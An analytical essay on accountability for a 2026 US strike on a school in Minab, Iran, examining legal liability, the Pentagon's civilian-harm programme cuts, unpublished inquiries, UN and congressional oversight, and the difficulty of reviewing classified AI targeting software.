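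Recording a person's name in a log does not give that person the means to prevent a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The officer who approves a strike is the easiest person to identify and may have had the least chance of finding the fault. An adviser given six minutes per file should not be blamed for missing something that would have taken thirty minutes to find. An investigator should ask who set the pace of review and whether that person knew which checks the reviewers would have to skip.

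Hathaway wrote the reform proposals in *“Mistakes” in War* without Khan. She argues that expanding individual criminal liability will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and she would emphasise the state's duty to correct those systems. Her argument is strongest when the same error recurs, because punishing one officer for an outdated database entry leaves the other outdated entries in place.

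### The precautions argument about Minab

Human Rights Watch argued in March 2026 that the Minab strike could not be a blameless mistake. Customary law requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the organization concluded from early reports of outdated data that US forces had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

Old data alone do not prove this, because a force can check an old entry carefully and still be deceived. Proof also requires a feasible check that would have exposed the error. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, points to the satellite images of the dividing wall and to photographs of uniformed pupils on the school's website. Just Security adds that the building was a fixed site that US forces could observe.

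The officers' strongest defence begins with what they knew. The main database listed an IRGC facility, several reviewers agreed, and they had more than 1,000 targets to examine within days. Under the US law of war manual, poor military judgement, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, insists that investigators must judge decisions on the information available at the time. He also thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty to protect civilians by locating a school so close to a military compound.

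But Boothby also weakens the defence. He writes that the long military build-up gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with the greatest care. Iran's failure would not release the United States from its own duty, and when a school stands beside a base, planners have reason to check which building is which. On the published evidence, Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument about precautions. The defence would be stronger if the file showed that an analyst had examined a recent, clear image and made an understandable mistake.

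The same defence is much stronger against a charge of war crimes. Marta Bo, writing for the Asser Institute, says the failures were so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That goes too far, because gross carelessness can be evidence of recklessness but is also consistent with staff who never considered that the building might be a school. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts were more cautious in April, saying that the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

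CNN's later report about dismissed alerts makes recklessness more plausible. Just Security had written that command responsibility was unlikely to apply without evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification. An alert that some Iranian records needed checking is less specific than that. However, Just Security's test, which requires a commander to have known or consciously disregarded clear information, is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known of their subordinates' crimes, though a prosecutor would first have to prove such a crime.

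Rona thinks prosecution may be possible under US law. The War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings, such as those dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. He argues that a school fits the list, so failing to take precautions is a crime. This theory is uncertain because the rule does not mention schools and, according to Just Security, the Act is aimed at intentional killing and injury. Rona sees no prospect of an investigation under the present administration, but says a later one could still prosecute because there is no time limit when a war crime causes death. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the ICC's treaty.

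According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. After US aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. At Minab, a dereliction charge could apply to an officer who ignored a duty to check the record, but not to a civilian intelligence analyst, a software supplier or the political leaders who set the deadline, because Article 92 covers only people in uniform.

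## Bodies that examine strikes afterwards

A dereliction charge over Minab would require a file showing who had a duty to check the database entry and what they did instead. If the commanders who approved the strike also control that file, outsiders have little reason to trust it. An oversight body is an institution that can examine the chain of decision from outside, such as an inspector general, a legislature or a UN mission.

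A good oversight body is independent of the people it examines, so that nobody with a stake in the outcome can pick the investigator or stop the work. It has the legal power to obtain records and enough technical knowledge to ask for the right logs. It hears from the people harmed, who often know things the military doesn't, such as who was in the vehicle near Barisha. It publishes reasons that readers can check, and somebody has to act on its findings or explain why they won't.

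Few bodies meet all of these tests. Four have dealt with the Minab strike or with the offices meant to prevent such strikes.

| Test | Pentagon inspector general | CENTCOM inquiry | UN mission | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside the chain of command, inside the department | Ordered by the commander whose forces carried out the strike | Outside both governments | Separate branch, divided by party |
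| Records | Broad legal access, with exceptions | Targeting records, messages and logs | No power to demand them | Subpoenas, if the majority agrees |
| Technical competence | Evaluated offices, tested no software | Can call on the system's users and engineers | Cannot test the software | Depends on staff and outside experts |
| Hearing for those harmed | Met advocacy groups | Interviewed service members | Can interview survivors | Can invite witnesses |
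| Published reasons | Yes, with redactions | None by late November 2026 | Yes, 18 pages | Letters and hearings |
| Power to cause change | Recommends | Commander can discipline staff and change procedures | Recommends | Can change laws and withhold money |

### The US civilian-harm offices

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom American forces had misidentified. A year later the Pentagon issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Congress separately required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises military commands and collects lessons from past strikes. Civilian-harm specialists mapped where civilians lived and gathered, and suggested ways to attack that would endanger them less. Commands did not have to ask the specialists to review a target,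 but the Los Angeles Times reports that such reviews had become routine.

Under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one. In an October 2026 letter to Hegseth, House members wrote that the Center of Excellence had gone from more than thirty staff to seven (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026).

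Officials involved in the Minab inquiry told Bloomberg that no specialist had reviewed the school, both because of these cuts and because commanders had chosen not to involve the specialists in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error. Finding schools near military sites was part of the specialists' work, so they would have had a better chance than most of noticing one with its own website. But a single person could not have mapped the surroundings of 1,000 targets in a few days.

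### What the inspector general found

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the action plan. The inspectors had started in October 2024, before the cuts, so they saw the programme grow and then shrink.

By February 2025, they found, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix to the same report lists six and five. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing or greatly reducing parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for a planned database of civilian-harm incidents, the steering committee stopped meeting and commands moved staff to other jobs. The Pentagon fully completed none of the objectives by the deadline.

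Ending a programme this way is awkward for accountability. A signed order would have given Congress reasons to examine and a person to question. Without one, each office could say it was waiting for a decision.

The programme's steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and people who tested the database found it unusable. The inspectors blame slow hiring and weak direction as well as the proposed cuts.

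Two of their less noticed findings matter for decision-support systems. The plan called for standard terms to describe how certain intelligence is. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, included such terms throughout its doctrine, which is only advisory. The Joint Staff also did not standardise how much confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. Two commands could therefore disagree about whether the invented block, with its 62% chance of being in military use, counts as positively identified.

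The other finding is that the Joint Staff gave the teams that assess civilian harm after a strike no minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. This may help explain why Airwars found no assessment that examined the technology behind a target. A standard form could include the name and version of the software that nominated the target.

### Two recommendations and the Pentagon's replies

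The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff work with the Center of Excellence to give commands sample guidance and training on topics such as positive identification. They also asked the Pentagon's policy office for a plan to comply with two laws, one requiring a civilian-casualty policy and an official to oversee compliance with it, and the other requiring the Center of Excellence.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a compliance plan. He replied that the department had appointed the official and that the centre still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff said that it already shared such materials and could not speed up its process for learning lessons without harming quality. The DoD Inspector General classed both recommendations as unresolved and asked for better answers by 12 June 2026.

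The inspectors sent out their draft on 30 September 2025, and Colby signed his reply on 11 December, 79 days before the Minab strike. A compliance plan might have taken longer than that to write, so nobody can show that one would have saved the school. But senior officials had a written warning about the programme before the war started. Joint Staff and command officials had told the inspectors that losing the money and staff increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

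Colby's legal argument has some merit because the centre still exists, though it is small. The argument is weaker on the centre's required duties. The unfinished database was supposed to help the centre fulfil three of its nine legal purposes, and the law on casualty policy requires the appointed official to oversee compliance, not just hold the title. The inspectors wrote that the department "may not comply" with its policy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

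The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the destruction of the programme. Just Security questions the evaluation's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general while the evaluation was under way, and his successor had earlier ties to the administration. Still, the published findings embarrass the Pentagon, and many match earlier research by the advocacy group CIVIC.

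Policy officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. US law generally entitles the inspector general to the department's records, but the defence secretary can block inquiries into operational plans or intelligence on national-security grounds, and Congress must then be told. Inspectors may find it even harder to get access to target files.

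### The unpublished Minab inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, ordered the full investigation, which began in March 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the investigation as independent, but Cooper also commands the forces that carried out the strike. An investigator from another command could still investigate honestly, though difficulty would arise if the findings criticised the headquarters that ordered the investigation.

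In May, Cooper told members of Congress he was committed to transparency. By 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The next day President Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

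In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections of 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relay the story.

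72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike by 22 November, after the election.

Some delay is normal, because lawyers have to review a report like this and several agencies may have to decide which passages to declassify. Removing the name of an intelligence source could easily take weeks. But none of this work depends on the date of an election, so if Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon timed publication for political reasons. The claim comes from anonymous officials, and the department could rebut it by publishing the date Cooper received the report and the steps taken since.

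### The UN fact-finding mission

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the Iranian government's repression of protests, and later widened the mandate. The mission can interview witnesses and analyse images, but it can't compel any government to share its files. Iran kept it out of the country during its earlier work.

On 17 September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd on the day of the Minab attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the report as 18 pages long and not binding. The United States denies responsibility for Lamerd.

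UN investigators usually find "reasonable grounds" when reliable and consistent information would lead a careful person to believe that something happened. That is enough to justify a criminal investigation, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a chance for the accused to respond.

The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". On verification, the mission agrees with Human Rights Watch, which has the stronger case on the published evidence. The claim about negligence is harder to establish from outside because it depends on what the planners and commanders knew. The Pentagon has their messages and the reported alerts about old records, which would help show this.

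The choice of crime is also debatable. Lawyers generally call an attack indiscriminate when nobody aims it at a specific military objective, or when the weapon can't be aimed at one. At Minab, planners chose a particular building, believed it was military and hit it. The mission's conclusion therefore depends on the argument that a force which barely checks its target has not directed the attack at a military objective. A court might accept that, but the argument goes further than saying the force failed to take precautions.

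The US response addressed none of this. The Pentagon declined to comment. The White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. It is reasonable to object that some of the council's members have terrible human-rights records. But the council set up this mission to investigate Iran, so the mission is unlikely to be a tool of Iranian propaganda. If the target file helps the American case, publishing it, even with redactions, would be a much better rebuttal.

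### Congress

In March 2026, 121 members of the House wrote to Hegseth demanding answers about civilian casualties in Iran. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine colleagues wrote that Hegseth's cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, as The Intercept (2026) reports. Crow and other House members wrote again on 8 October, after a reported US strike killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak.

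A defence secretary can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena, but issuing a subpoena generally requires the majority party's support, and Republicans held the majority in both chambers throughout 2026. On 3 March Hegseth also ordered that congressional delegations to CENTCOM's region receive no help without his personal approval. The Pentagon refused to let Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, visit CENTCOM's base in Qatar, and it also refused base visits to the Republican Joni Ernst. Visiting a wartime base may be dangerous, but a closed briefing in Washington would avoid that danger.

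Congress can also legislate on civilian harm and military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. The House passed its version of the 2027 act in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the two chambers were still negotiating a joint text after the election. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still treated some of the act's contents as unsettled. Amendments on civilian harm or military AI in either chamber's version have no legal force until both chambers agree on them and the act becomes law.

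The Pentagon might also not follow a new requirement. Congress has already required a casualty policy and a Center of Excellence, and whether the Pentagon is following those laws is in dispute. Withholding money may be more effective. In the 2026 act, Congress held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar clause could require the Minab report by a set date.

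Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. Their committees could then subpoena the report, Maven's logs and Palantir's contract, though they would still need someone who can interpret the logs.

### The German inquiry into Kunduz

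Germany's constitution requires the defence committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to open an inquiry if a quarter of the committee's members request one, even if they are all from the opposition. The committee then has powers much like a court's to summon witnesses and obtain evidence.

In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of people, including many civilians. Klein had relied heavily on an informant who reported that only insurgents were there. A committee of the German Parliament opened an inquiry in December 2009 and reported in October 2011. Relatives could not make Parliament prosecute anyone, and federal prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010. But when Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, the court counted the parliamentary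 inquiry as a source of public scrutiny and ruled in 2021 that Germany had investigated adequately.

The German model protects the start of an inquiry better than its conclusions. The governing parties and the opposition disagreed about Klein's decision, and the committee took much of its evidence in secret. A quarter of a committee can also open an inquiry mainly to embarrass a minister, but that inquiry can still obtain the target file, which a letter sent in good faith might not produce.

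### The double black box

AI systems in secret military programmes are hard to examine for two reasons. Classification keeps the public and most legislators from seeing what the military does, and the officials inside the military who are allowed to look may not understand how the software reached its output. The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name.

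Overcoming only the secrecy or only the opacity of the software doesn't help much. A member of Congress with a security clearance could read the whole file on the hypothetical block and learn only that the software reported 95% confidence. A software engineer without a clearance would know what to test but could not obtain the system.

Commercial secrecy also makes outside review harder. A supplier may treat its code, models and test results as trade secrets, and a government that buys the right to use software does not necessarily buy the right to show it to an outside reviewer. Outsiders therefore can't check Palantir's denial that its software was at fault at Minab. Palantir has former senior officers with high-level clearances working at CENTCOM's headquarters to keep the software running, so it can see far more than the public's representatives.

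The military has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published target file might reveal that a particular phone was tapped, or help the enemy identify an informant. If Iran learned that a detector performs badly in snow or relies on roof aerials, it could hide its headquarters accordingly. Witnesses may be less candid if they expect their statements to be published, and early publication can prejudice a trial.

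These reasons for secrecy apply to particular facts and often weaken with time. Iran already knows that missiles hit the school and what the building was used for. Releasing the date of the image in the target file would reveal little about American satellites, because commercial satellites had photographed the same site. US rules also forbid officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or avoid embarrassment, though usually only someone with access to the information would notice if they did.

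### Partial remedies

**Preserving logs** sacrifices the least secrecy, because the logs can stay inside the military. They should include a decision record like the one in the worked example, along with the exact software version and data, so that a reviewer can run the system again. CENTCOM could not say whether AI had contributed to a strike in Iraq two years earlier, and even an investigator with full legal authority cannot recover a log that nobody kept. Contracts also need to require suppliers to keep old models, because a supplier that replaces its model every few months may otherwise delete them.

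Logs are useful only to someone who can interpret them, which is the argument for **technical experts with security clearance**. In the invented example of the block, an expert working in a secure room could repeat the engineer's test of removing the database entry. The expert could then publish one sentence saying that the flag depended on an outdated entry, without revealing anything about the model or the sensors.

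The public would have to trust that expert, but few people have both the clearance and the skills, and many of them have worked for the military or its suppliers. Parliament or Congress should therefore choose the experts. The experts should disclose their past employers and report how many files they requested and how many the military refused. The number of refusals reveals no secrets and would have been useful in the debate over access at the Pentagon.

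**Redacted findings** let readers judge some of the evidence. A good comparison is the Army's inquiry into another attack in the same war, in which an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Army briefed at least three of the bereaved families in mid-November, one of them for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The Associated Press obtained the report on 2 December. Censors had completely blanked out more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

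The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths. But the censors left in sworn statements from soldiers who had worried about the port's defences, so readers of the report could see that the conclusion conflicts with some of the evidence. A one-page summary would have hidden the conflict. Several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability, so redacted findings don't necessarily satisfy the people harmed. The families in Minab have not received even an acknowledgement of responsibility.

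Aggregate error reports reveal the least about any single strike. The Pentagon already publishes an annual report on civilian casualties, and it could add how many attacks were on targets nominated by software and how many of those attacks hit the wrong target.

The reported error rate would depend heavily on how the Pentagon looked for mistakes. Suppose software nominated the targets of 2,000 strikes in a year. If the Pentagon counts only the complaints it has accepted, say five, it will report an error rate of 0.25%. If it instead picks 100 of the strikes at random, investigates each thoroughly and finds four mistakes, the estimate is 4%, or 80 strikes. With a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 200, but even 30 is six times the number of accepted complaints. An aggregate report should therefore state how many strikes the investigators examined and how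 they chose them. The families in Minab would still need a report on the strike that hit the school to learn why it happened.
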